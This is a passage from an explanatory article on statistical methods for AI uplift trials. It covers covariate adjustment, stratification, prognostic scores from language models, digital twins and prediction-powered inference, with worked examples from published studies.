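Lin also simulated a trial with 1,000 people in which the covariate predicted the effect much better than it predicted the results. With three-quarters of the people in one arm, ordinary adjustment raised the standard error from 0.093 to 0.171, while fitting a separate line in each arm lowered it to 0.080. With equal arms, both methods lowered it from about 0.052 to 0.046. The bias of the separate-lines estimate was around 6% of its standard error, under conditions Lin chose to be unfavourable.

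Freedman wrote elsewhere that with regression "almost anything can happen". Lin, in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, called that too nihilistic, which seems right for a two-arm trial with equal arms and a handful of covariates. Freedman's warning applies more strongly to three-arm trials, such as Anthropic's comparison of two models with an internet-only group. If one regression covers all three arms with a single theta, the third arm's data affect the comparison between the other two, and adjustment can lose precision even when the arms are the same size. In one of Freedman's examples, with n participants, the true variance of a comparison is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n or 5/n, depending only on how much results vary in the arm not being compared. Fitting a separate line in each arm avoids the loss of precision here too.

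Adjustment may not help in very small trials, because estimating each theta uses up information. If the covariates roughly follow bell curves, K of them must together explain more than K ÷ (N − 3) of the variance for adjustment to help, where N is the total number of people. For five covariates, that threshold is 3% in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', but 33% in Anthropic's comparison of 6 people with 12, where using one good covariate would probably be better than using five.

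Cross-fitting, which predicts each participant's result using a model fitted only to other people, can also remove the bias entirely (Opper, 2021, *Improving Average Treatment Effect Estimates in Small-Scale Randomized Controlled Trials*). To guarantee an unbiased estimate, the model must leave out pairs, with one person from each arm, rather than one person at a time. This is because if exactly 50 of 100 people get the treatment, the assignments of any 99 reveal the last one. In a simulation with New York City school data, Opper's method cut the variance by 55% to 70%. The reduction in uplift studies is likely to be smaller, because a school's average result is probably much easier to predict than one novice's.

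Taking theta from outside the trial, such as from an earlier study, also keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. So does using a complete prediction made without the trial's results, which is part of the appeal of predictions from language models.

Lin thinks the best reasons for preferring unadjusted estimates are transparency and the danger of specification search, in which researchers try one set of covariates after another until the result looks good. With six candidate covariates there are 64 possible sets. Researchers can guard against this by naming the covariates and the method before seeing any comparison between the arms, and by also reporting the unadjusted estimate.

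EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment*, a guide from a network of researchers who run political field experiments, advises choosing covariates for how well they should predict the outcome and ignoring imbalance. Teams are often tempted to adjust only for covariates that turn out to be unbalanced, but the usual standard errors assume that the choice of covariates doesn't depend on the random assignment. Adjusting for a good predictor also helps when the arms are perfectly balanced on it. The estimate stays the same, but its standard error shrinks because the method would have corrected any imbalance.

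### Pass-or-fail outcomes

Most laboratory uplift trials record whether each person succeeded, and covariates explain less of the variation in pass-or-fail outcomes. Luck is part of the reason, as in the earlier example of laboratory experience. A pass mark also loses information, because someone who just misses it counts the same as someone who never got started.

Suppose a pre-test and an underlying score on the task both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, so the pre-test explains 25% of the variance in the score. The same pre-test explains only about 16% of the variance in passing if half of the participants pass, 12% if 20% pass, and 7% if 6.6% pass, as in Hong and colleagues' internet arm. A team that can grade the work on a scale will therefore usually gain more from adjustment than one that records only passes, though a scale doesn't help if the question is whether anyone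 finishes.

Yes-or-no outcomes also make it easy to change the question by accident. Researchers often analyse them with logistic regression, which models the odds of success and reports the effect as an odds ratio. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives an invented example in which half the patients carry a biological marker:

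| Patients | Success with drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 points |
| Without the marker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 points |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 points |

The odds ratio is 8.0 in both groups but only 4.8 in the population as a whole. This is not a failure of randomization. Differences average across the groups, so 33.8 is the average of 46.7 and 21.0, apart from rounding, but odds ratios do not. A logistic regression that includes the marker estimates the 8.0, which applies to patients with the same marker status. A regression that omits the marker estimates the 4.8, which compares giving the drug to everyone with giving it to no one. Two uplift studies with identical success rates could therefore publish different odds ratios only because one adjusted for more covariates, and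 a reader might conclude that the AI model in that study was more dangerous.

To get the population figure and still benefit from the covariates, the FDA describes an averaging method, also called standardization or g-computation. For an uplift study the steps are:

1. Fit a logistic regression of success on arm and the covariates named in advance.
2. Use it to predict every participant's chance of success with AI, including participants who were in the control arm.
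3. Average those predictions over the whole study.
4. Predict every participant's chance of success without AI, again including everyone.
5. Average those predictions too.
6. Compare the two averages, as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

Suppose that in the FDA's drug trial, 60% of the drug arm and 40% of the placebo arm have the marker by chance, and that success rates within each group match the table. The raw rates are then 58.0% and 15.7%, a difference of 42.3 points. The averaging method applies both arms' rates to the same population, half of which has the marker, and returns the difference to 33.8 points. In a real trial the rates within each group would also vary by chance, so the correction would not be perfect.

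### How much adjustment has saved in practice

Schochet's *Is Regression Adjustment Supported by the Neyman Model for Causal Inference?* checked the method in theory and on data from eight large social experiments. Arbour and colleagues report that adjustment reduced the variance in those experiments by a median of roughly 25%, with a range from under 10% to over 50%. Lin adds that the covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome and the outcome was either a standardized test score or the cost of care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

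Medical trials have gained less. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 trials with 29,094 participants and 574 treatment comparisons. Adjustment reduced variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. In the study of 20% against 40% success, which needs 79 people per arm, a 13.3% reduction would lower that number to 69, and a 4.6% reduction would lower it to 75.

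The 4.6% is a median over many methods, some of them poor choices. A plain linear regression on a short standard list (the earlier value of the outcome, any factors used in the randomization, age, sex and weight) achieved a median reduction of 10.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine-learning methods added no precision and failed more often. One of them returned no result in 12% of yes-or-no comparisons when it used every covariate. The failures occurred mostly with rare outcomes, because a model cannot learn to predict success from a subset of participants in which nobody succeeded. Hong and colleagues' main outcome, with nine successes among 153 people, is rare enough that this could happen.

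Shao and colleagues also counted how often adjustment changed whether a result was statistically significant. With linear regression on the short list, 6% of the continuous comparisons became significant and 2% stopped being significant. With all available covariates, the figures were 17% and 4%. Some of the larger gain may not be real, because the team had to use estimated variances, which tend to be too low when a small trial adjusts for many covariates. In real trials, nobody knows which of the newly significant results are true.

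Uplift studies probably span this range. A study that tests biology or coding knowledge, with a similar test beforehand, resembles the school experiments in which adjustment helped most. The result of a single pass-or-fail attempt at a laboratory procedure is more like the yes-or-no medical outcomes.

### What an uplift study could measure beforehand

A skill pre-test is the obvious covariate to collect, and EGAP singles out pre-tests as especially valuable predictors. In a cybersecurity study, everyone could try a few short problems without AI before the researchers assign them to arms. The test should be long enough that scores reflect lasting differences between people more than luck on the day. If only half of the variation in scores is lasting, adjustment removes only half as much variance as it would with a perfect measure of the same skill. Such a test adds little to the length of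 a long trial. Hong and colleagues' participants had 156 scheduled hours each, so an extra hour of testing would make up for the added time if it removed as little as 0.7% of the variance. In a 20-minute online study, a five-minute pre-test has to remove 20% to do the same.

Reasoning tests suit tasks that nobody in the study has tried before. Hong and colleagues found an exploratory link between these scores and cell culture, but most people succeeded at that task, so we don't know whether the scores would also identify the few who complete everything.

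Experience with AI is a less obvious covariate because it may predict results in the AI arm but hardly matter in the control arm. If its correlation with the outcome is 0.5 in the AI arm and zero in the control arm, and the arms are otherwise alike, adjustment removes about 6% of the variance, compared with 25% if the correlation were 0.5 in both. A team would want the measure anyway to see who benefits most. Teams should collect it before randomization, because a few weeks with an AI system can change how experienced people say they are.

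For persuasion studies, the natural covariate is the participant's opinion before the conversation, measured on the same scale as the final question. Opinions on familiar political issues are fairly stable, and if the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, a study could get the same precision with 36% of the participants it would need without adjustment.

Asking people for their opinion beforehand may change the effect of the AI. People who have just stated a view may stick to it to look consistent, which would make the AI seem less persuasive than it is. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because both arms answer the early question. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is an estimate of the effect on people who have just stated their opinion.

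*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested whether measuring the outcome before treatment changes the treatment effect. Across six studies in political science, it compared survey experiments that measured the outcome only at the end with designs that measured it more than once. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeated measurement was substantially more precise. This is good evidence against a large distortion, but a modest one is harder to rule out. If a study gives half its participants a pre-test and compares the effect in the two halves, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect. Survey experiments also mostly use short texts, and people may feel more pressure to stay consistent when arguing with a chatbot. A large persuasion study could check for this by omitting the pre-test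 for a random part of its sample.

### Stratified randomization

Researchers can also prevent imbalance instead of correcting it. In stratified randomization, or blocking, they sort participants into groups by a covariate and randomize separately within each group. If 40 of 100 recruits have laboratory experience, 20 of the 40 go to each arm, so neither arm can get most of the experienced people by chance.

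In large studies, blocking and adjustment achieve much the same thing. According to EGAP, blocking has its biggest advantage in small studies, because they are more likely to end up with lopsided arms and have little data for estimating theta. But blocking needs the covariate before assignment, which is awkward when participants join one at a time. It also works only with a few coarse groups, whereas adjustment can use exact scores. Dividing 30 people by experience, education and reasoning score soon produces groups of one or two.

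The analysis should also account for the blocking. The FDA warns that standard errors which ignore stratification are likely to be too large, so a team that blocks but leaves the blocks out of its analysis can end up with an interval as wide as one from simple randomization. Blocking is easy to combine with covariate adjustment. For example, a team could split recruits at the median pre-test score, randomize within each half, and then adjust for the exact score.

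## Using a model's prediction as a covariate

A team that measures experience, education, reasoning and skill before a trial soon has more covariates than a small trial can use, because the analysis must estimate a theta for each one. The team can instead adjust for a single number called a prognostic score, which is the result a model predicts for a participant from what the team knew before randomization. The team adjusts for this score as it would for a pre-test score.

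In Anthropic's comparison of 6 people with 12, adjusting for a single score helps if it explains more than about 7% of the variance, while adjusting for five covariates helps only if they explain more than 33%. This advantage exists only if the model that produces the score was trained on data from outside the trial. Training it on the same 18 people would still use the trial data to estimate how to combine the covariates, just in an earlier step.

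### Why a bad prediction does little harm

In the invented example from the start, half the novices have laboratory experience and a 35% chance of success, while the rest have a 5% chance. A far too optimistic model might predict 80% for the experienced novices and 60% for the others. The predictions then differ by 20 points and the real success rates by 30, so the prediction's slope in the regression is 1.5. If the AI arm's average prediction happens to be 4 points higher than the control arm's, the analysis subtracts 6 points from the apparent uplift.

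The model overestimates success by 50 points on average, but this error is the same in both arms and cancels out. Forecasts without it would explain the same 14% of the variance and lead to exactly the same correction. A useful prediction therefore only has to distinguish stronger participants from weaker ones.

If the predictions are pure noise, the slope is near zero and the adjusted estimate is roughly the difference in means, as Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues (2023) explain in *Precise unbiased estimation in randomized experiments using auxiliary observational data*. They also note that predictions that rank people in reverse order can still help, because the slope becomes negative.

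Arbour and colleagues call this the "do no harm" property. It holds fully only in large samples, because estimating a slope for a useless prediction adds a little noise. If the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, this noise raises the variance by about 0.7% in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' and about 7% in a trial with 18 people.

### Models trained on people outside the trial

Drug companies often have records from earlier trials of the same disease. In prognostic covariate adjustment, researchers train a model on those past patients, freeze it, and use it to predict how each new patient would do without the drug. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, accepted the method for trials with continuous outcomes in a 2022 opinion. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions get worse and the trial gains less precision, but the comparison between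 the arms still includes only the new patients.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tried the same idea on 33 experiments in ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics. Each experiment compared two ways of teaching a topic, such as text hints and video hints, and recorded whether students completed the assignment. A typical experiment had 294 students and a standard error of about four percentage points. They trained a neural network on the homework records of 141,039 students who were in none of the experiments, then used it to predict each participant's chance of finishing.

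Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues first subtracted each prediction from the student's result, which amounts to fixing the slope at 1. This improved precision in 27 of the 33 experiments but reduced it in two, and in one of those the loss was like removing about 45% of the students. When they instead estimated the slope from the experiment, none of the 33 lost any noticeable precision. The largest gain was like doubling the number of students.

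Ordinary covariates, such as the share of earlier problems a student got right, could have made the estimates in most of these experiments considerably more precise. Adding the network's prediction to those covariates was equivalent to recruiting more than 10% more students in only six experiments, though in one of them it was equivalent to recruiting over 65% more.

Uplift researchers have no comparable archive of novices trying to produce a virus, and Hong and colleagues' trial had too few successes to train a model on.

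### Asking a language model instead

A large language model might be able to predict participants' results because it has already learned from a vast amount of writing about people and what they do. The researchers describe a participant and the task, then ask the model for the likely result with AI and again without it. This is called zero-shot prediction because the prompt contains no examples of results from the trial. If the model has no information about anyone's result or assignment, the researchers can use its predictions as covariates, like age or education, without cross-fitting.

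Arbour and colleagues argue that experimenters can use such predictions in the regression they already run, without any new statistics. They first tested this on two survey experiments with 600 people each. The experiments examined whether people are more likely to choose organ donation or green energy when it is the default than when they have to opt in.

The participants had already answered 500 survey questions. For each person, the team gave the language model GPT-5.4 a profile of about 127,000 characters and asked it to answer as that person would, once under each version of the question. A simulation of a specific person like this is called a digital twin.

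Within each arm, the predictions correlated with real choices at about 0.13 on organ donation and 0.37 on green energy. They therefore explained about 2% and 14% of the variance, which is the most a correctly centred adjustment could remove. Including predictions for both versions of the question raised the explained variance slightly, to 2.7% and 14.3%. Adding 27 summary scores from the survey raised it to 4.5% and 16.4%.

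A much simpler model did at least as well. The team asked GPT-5.4 to pick ten background measures likely to matter for each choice, without showing it any results, and fitted a ridge regression to them, which is a linear regression that keeps the coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. This explained about 4% of the variance for organ donation and 14% for green energy. The survey had asked directly about environmental attitudes, so even a simple regression could use those answers to predict who would choose green energy.

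Two commercial experiments were less encouraging. One randomly assigned customers to receive a marketing email or not, and recorded whether they visited the retailer's website. Arbour and colleagues used 42,613 customers and gave the model eight facts about each, such as how recently the customer had bought something. The other tested a new way of ranking search results on an online platform. The team used 5,000 of the 13.2 million users. Another language model, o3, read a written summary of each user's last week of activity and estimated how likely the user was to "convert", meaning take the action the platform wanted.

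| Experiment | Language model read | Variance explained by its prediction | Variance explained by a simpler predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | Answers to 500 questions | 2.1% | 4% (ridge regression) |
| Green energy | Answers to 500 questions | 13.7% | 14% (ridge regression) |
| Marketing email | Eight facts about purchases | 1.1% | 2.9% (ridge regression) |
| Search ranking | Summary of a week's activity | 1.3% | 15.5% (earlier value of the outcome) |

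Together, the two predictors explained 16.4% of the variance in the search experiment, so the language model added less than one percentage point to ordinary CUPED. It did not clearly beat the simpler predictor in any of the four experiments. But all four had good structured data, and the email and search experiments also had thousands of real results for fitting a regression, while a small uplift study might have neither.

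### Digital twins as a replacement for missing results

Each participant's result in the other arm is missing, and the digital-twin estimate fills it in with the twin's answer. For someone in the AI arm, the estimated effect is their real result minus the simulated result without AI. For someone in the control arm, it is the simulated result with AI minus their real result. The estimate is the average of these differences.

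Arbour and colleagues calculated it for both survey experiments. The real data gave effects of 0.04 for organ donation and 0.25 for green energy, measured as a change in the share of people who chose the option. The digital twins gave −0.28 and −0.20. The method also appeared more precise, with a calculated variance 49% lower for organ donation and 13% lower for green energy. Its 95% interval for green energy would run from about −0.27 to −0.12, so a researcher who trusted it would confidently conclude that the default made people less likely to choose green energy.

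When the arms are the same size, the digital-twin estimate is roughly the average of the experiment's estimate and the effect in the simulation. This implies that the simulated effects were about −0.6 in both experiments. Adding participants would not correct this, because half of the estimate always comes from the simulation.

Used as a covariate, the same predictions don't do this damage, even if the model is badly wrong about the effect of the treatment, because the regression uses them only to correct for chance differences between the arms. For that, they only need to give some indication of which people are more likely to say yes.

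Arbour and colleagues also tried a version that corrects the predictions for their average error but does not rescale them, as in the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. That version is unbiased, but it raised the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy, because a weak prediction that isn't scaled down adds more noise than it removes.

Researchers disagree about how far simulated people can replace real ones. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of experimenters from universities and from companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participants agreed that any evidence needs testing against its intended use, but disagreed about whether synthetic evidence can ever substitute for a live experiment. Chou and colleagues point out that a language model may reproduce people's answers without being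 able to predict how a new treatment would change them. The survey experiments are a clear example. The danger is even greater for an uplift study, because its purpose is to measure the effect of AI.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Most novices fail at hard laboratory tasks, so a model that has to answer yes or no will usually predict failure for everyone, and a prediction that is the same for everyone explains none of the variation in outcomes. In the invented example, the correct yes-or-no forecast is "no" both for novices with a 35% chance of success and for those with a 5% chance, but a probability forecast distinguishes the two groups.

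Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They asked a language model which of 1,003 people facing drug-related charges would be arrested again within four years, and it predicted that none would.

Arbour and colleagues describe three ways to get a graded answer:

- Read the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" before it picks one. This needs only one query per person.
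- Ask the same question 10 to 20 times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how often the model answers yes.
- Ask directly for a number between 0 and 100.

The best of these methods seems to depend on the task. In the survey experiments, reading the word probabilities raised the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.13 for organ donation and from 0.36 to 0.37 for green energy. With the marketing email, reading the word probabilities and repeating the question both failed, because the model was almost certain that most customers would not visit. Only asking directly for a number produced useful predictions. The team had expected these numbers to be poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance might not happen 30% of the time, but this matters little for a covariate because the regression rescales it.

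Lowe and colleagues found another solution, which was to show the model two people at a time and ask which was more likely to be arrested again. They asked about every pair in both orders, because the model slightly favoured whichever person came first. Each person's score was the number of times the model picked them. People often find it easier to compare two cases than to score one, and the same may be true of language models.

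Comparing everyone with everyone else in a trial of 153 people takes 23,256 queries, but these would cost only a few dollars at the prices Lowe and colleagues paid. Doing the same for 19,053 students would have taken more than 360 million queries, so in that study they compared students only within groups of about ten.

### When free text makes the difference

Lowe and colleagues applied their comparisons to three studies, all with GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. The results varied a lot.

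The first was a trial in which scientific journals made randomly chosen papers free to read, to see whether this led to more citations. The analysis covered 1,248 papers in five journals. The data included only four covariates, such as the number of authors, but every paper also had a title and an abstract. The model compared papers on how many citations they would probably get and on ten other qualities, including how well written they were and how much they contributed. Precision improved in all five journals. In *Science*, the gain was equivalent to having nearly 50% more papers, or reducing the variance by almost a third. The papers date from 2007, so the model's training data might have included information about how often some of them were cited, though Lowe and colleagues found no sign that the model used it.

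In every journal, the ten quality scores together helped more than the direct prediction of citations. A team with a lot of text may therefore do better if a model scores the text on several features and the regression combines them, rather than if the model gives one overall forecast. However, ten scores use up more degrees of freedom than one forecast, which matters in a small trial.

In the study of rearrests, which had no free text, the predictions did not help. The model relied on people's criminal records, but in this group those records barely predicted rearrest. General knowledge can be wrong about the people in a study. The standard errors were nearly the same with and without the prediction, so the mistake did very little harm.

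The third study was a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students who had all taken a similar test beforehand. Here the predictions did add some new information, but they improved precision only as much as enrolling 3% more students would have, because the pre-test already captured most of what could be predicted.

Participants' own words may also help. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a trial of smartphone treatments for depression in which participants had answered the usual background questions and also written why they joined and what they first thought of the app. Its method, CALM, first removes from the language model's prediction whatever the ordinary covariates already explain. It then gives the remainder a weight that can differ between groups of participants, so that the analysis relies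 on the model only where it predicts well.

In simulated trials with 400 to 2,000 participants, CALM gave more precise estimates than standard adjustment even without the free text, and adding the text improved precision further. But the simulated outcomes came from a model that used the text as an input, so the text was likely to be informative. It is less certain how much the text would help in a real trial.

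Ruan and colleagues also found that a language model's predictions can bias the estimates if the prompt includes results from other participants in the same trial as examples. A few such examples usually improve the predictions. To prevent the bias, CALM averages over many random sets of examples and keeps those participants separate from the ones it analyses. When the team skipped these precautions and used the predictions as ordinary covariates, the bias grew with the number of examples. In the real trial, this produced a statistically significant fall in depression scores that the researchers attribute to the bias. Predictions made without examples did not bias the estimates.

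An uplift study should collect informative writing from participants before randomization. For example, they could spend 20 minutes describing how they would approach a related task, what they would look up first and where they would expect to go wrong. A regression can't use a page of writing directly, and a trial with 50 people is too small to train a model to interpret it, but a language model could compare the answers in pairs or score them for relevant knowledge and planning. If the team already has a long skill pre-test, the writing will probably add much less.

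### Gains in small samples

All else being equal, a language model's prediction should help most when a trial has too little data to train a good predictor. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* by repeatedly drawing small random samples from completed survey experiments on topics such as fear of terrorism and attitudes to environmentally friendly lifestyles. Three language models predicted each person's answer under both conditions from a short description with details such as age, income and political views.

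The method calculates one estimate using standard adjustment and one using each language model, then averages them with weights chosen to minimize the variance. If the language models predict badly, the standard estimate gets most of the weight.

The combined estimate needed up to 20% fewer participants to match the precision of a standard analysis of 75 people, or as few as 60. In small samples, the variance was 5% to 30% lower, depending on the experiment and the method of comparison. In larger samples, the advantage over standard adjustment shrank to 2% or 3%. An adjustment model fitted to 50 people is unreliable, whereas the language model's predictions already reflect roughly how age or politics relates to the answer. With more participants, the standard model can estimate that relationship from the study's own data.

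The result is relevant to most uplift studies, which are in this small range. But the 20% is a best case, and it comes from opinions on public issues, which language models' training data covers extensively. De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn that the gains depend on how well the models' training covered the subject. They also found that larger models predicted better than smaller ones, and that averaging answers across several versions of a prompt reduced the errors. A team could take both steps at little cost.

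### Forecasts from the participants

The people in a study may know more about their own chances of success than any model does. One well-known trial of AI assistance used participants' own forecasts. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

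Before each task was randomly assigned to a condition, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a few long ones assigned to the same condition could have distorted the comparison. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts as a measure of difficulty in a regression with the logarithm of the time taken as the outcome, which expresses the effect of AI as a percentage. The study randomized tasks, so the covariate described a task instead of a person.

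The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted a large reduction. As with the digital twins, a forecast can be wrong about the effect of AI and still be a good covariate if the tasks people expect to take longer do take longer.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation, within each arm, between the logarithms of the forecast and actual times. At a correlation of 0.5, the 246 tasks would give as much precision as about 328 tasks analysed without forecasts, and at 0.7, as much as about 482. METR has published its data, so a team planning a similar study can calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

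METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true reduction was probably larger.

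The problem arose because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Holding back tasks before the coin flip doesn't bias the estimate for the remaining tasks, but the result then applies only to work that people are willing to do without AI.

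Tasks dropped after the coin flip are a more serious problem, because the remaining tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty could correct part of this bias, but not if developers drop tasks for reasons the forecasts don't capture.

METR is therefore considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that the researchers choose. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, though this would reduce power. Predictions of task difficulty are useful when each developer works under both conditions, as Zhang and colleagues' novices did, because difficulty is then the main source of noise. If each developer worked under only one condition, researchers would need a good prediction of how fast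 that developer is.

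## Prediction-powered inference: extra people or cheaper grading

The predictions discussed so far were about the people or tasks in a study and used only information from before randomization. A language model can also predict results for people who never take part, or score finished work that no expert has read. A team can easily produce thousands of these predictions, but it doesn't know in advance how wrong they are. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages many predictions and corrects the average using a smaller number of measured results.

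Predictions for extra people add almost nothing to an uplift estimate. An autograder, a language model that scores participants' finished work, can replace a good part of the expert grading, but it doesn't reduce the number of participants needed.

### Estimating one average

Suppose 100 people in the AI arm each write a laboratory protocol. An autograder scores all 100 protocols on a ten-point scale, and experts score a random 25. Those 25 are labelled, meaning that the team has measured their true result, and the other 75 are unlabelled.

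The autograder gives the unlabelled protocols an average of 6.2. On the labelled ones its average is 6.0 and the experts' is 5.4, so it scores 0.6 points too high. The PPI estimate for the whole arm is 6.2 − 0.6 = 5.6. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the general formula is

estimate = average prediction on the N unlabelled cases + average of (true result − prediction) on the n labelled cases

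Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that this estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population and the prediction model was not trained on the labelled results. Choosing which cases to label at random guarantees the first condition. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The paper extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

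The two parts of the estimate come from different cases, so their variances add up:

variance = (variance of predictions ÷ N) + (variance of errors ÷ n)

Without predictions, the estimate's variance would be the variance of the results divided by n. If N is large, the first term nearly disappears, and PPI helps as long as the prediction errors vary less than the results.

### Why weak predictions need a weight

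Prediction errors can easily vary more than the results themselves. If predictions and results have the same variance, σ², and their correlation is ρ, the errors have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Arbour and colleagues give the general condition that the slope in a regression of results on predictions must be at least one half.

In the example with 25 labelled and 75 unlabelled protocols, a correlation of 0.8 makes the 25 expert grades as informative as 34 expert grades alone. With a correlation of 0.3, they are only as informative as 14, and the team would have done better to ignore the autograder. Unscaled predictions raised the variance in Arbour and colleagues' survey experiments for the same reason.

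Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve it by giving the predictions a weight, lambda:

estimate = average result on labelled cases + lambda × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases)

A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. As with theta in covariate adjustment, any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is lowest at

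lambda = covariance of results and predictions ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of predictions]

Substituting this weight gives

variance = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 − rho² × N/(n + N))

With a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, the best weight in the example is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 25/75) = 0.6. The estimate becomes 5.4 + 0.6 × (6.2 − 6.0) = 5.52.

A simulation in *PPI++* shows how much the weight can matter. It used 10,000 unlabelled cases, and the predictions were the true results plus random noise with the same variance as the results. The slope is then one half, so the original PPI does no better than using the labelled cases alone. The correlation is 0.71, so the best weight cuts the variance by almost half.

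### Why extra people cancel out

A team might run an uplift trial and also collect questionnaires from 10,000 people who never take part. A model predicts everyone's result from the questionnaire, giving one prediction per person. Applying the weighted formula to each arm, with the same weight in both, gives

AI arm: average result + lambda × (average prediction for extra people − average prediction in AI arm)

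control arm: average result + lambda × (average prediction for extra people − average prediction in control arm)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

uplift = difference in means − lambda × (average prediction in AI arm − average prediction in control arm)

The extra people's average appears in both lines, so it cancels, leaving ordinary covariate adjustment with lambda in place of theta. For a given weight, the team would get the same estimate without the 10,000 questionnaires.

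*Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* (Poulet, Tran and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for a two-arm drug trial, using a model of how a disease progresses without treatment. The paper shows that in large samples the formula is equivalent to a regression on the prediction with a separate slope in each arm, so both methods need the same number of patients.

Because of this cancellation, sample-size tables for PPI can make unlabelled cases look more useful than they are in a randomized trial. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how many labelled cases a study needs to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. The usual method needs 175 per group, while PPI++ needs 91 if it has 5,000 unlabelled cases and predictions that correlate at 0.7 with the outcome. In a randomized trial, covariate adjustment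 with the same predictions would need about 90 per arm and no unlabelled cases. The unlabelled cases are useful when the groups were not randomized, because the groups' average predictions may then differ for reasons other than chance.

There is an exception to the cancellation when the model predicts each person's result both with and without AI, and the predicted uplift differs from person to person. The extra people's average predicted uplift then stays in the estimate. Using a different weight in each arm has the same effect. The extra people can then help if the team wants the average uplift in a wider population, because the participants may by chance include too many people who benefit a lot. The extra people don't help if the team only wants the average for its participants.

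The gain from extra people is usually tiny. Suppose that AI raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points for half the population and by 10 points for the other half, and that the trial has 79 people per arm, with success rates of 20% without AI and 40% with it. The variance of uplift between the two halves is 0.01, which contributes 0.01 ÷ 158 = 0.00006 to the variance of the estimate, out of a total of 0.40 ÷ 79 = 0.0051. An unlimited supply of extra people could remove only about 1% of the variance, and even this requires the participants to be a random sample of the wider population, which volunteers for an uplift study seldom are.

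The same reasoning applies to mixed-subjects designs, which combine human participants with people simulated by a language model. Chen and colleagues describe work by Broska, Howes and van Loon that uses the PPI++ variance formula to choose how many of each to include on a fixed budget. For a survey that estimates one average, simulated respondents can help. In a two-arm trial, simulating thousands of additional people adds little to simulating the participants themselves. (Counting simulated people as members of the control arm is a different method, and it can produce false positives.)

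### Results from clinical trials

A prediction may work much better in one arm than in the other. A model trained on untreated patients predicts what will happen without the drug, so Poulet and colleagues consider it bold to assume that the model will predict equally well for people who take it. Their cautious design therefore keeps the treated arm at full size and shrinks only the control arm. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, and the correlation between predictions and outcomes is zero or higher in the treated arm, the control arm can shrink to √(1 − rho²) of its usual size, where rho is the correlation among controls. The control arm can then be 13% smaller with a correlation of 0.5, and 40% smaller with 0.8.

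With a correlation of 0.5, an uplift study with 79 people per arm could reduce its control arm to 69. The reduction is modest, but it doesn't depend on predicting who will benefit from AI.

In *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients*, Tran, Poulet and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a completed trial of 45 patients, similar in size to many uplift studies. The patients had a rare inherited disease that damages coordination. For a year, 22 took the drug riluzole and 23 took a placebo. The team trained several prediction models on data from 937 clinic visits by 218 other patients. The best model explained about 14% of the variance in how much the trial patients' symptoms changed, and the estimated variance of the treatment effect fell from 0.407 to 0.342, which is like adding about nine patients. The 95% interval became roughly 8% narrower, but it had originally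 run from −1.5 to 1.0 points around an estimate of −0.25, so the trial was still inconclusive.

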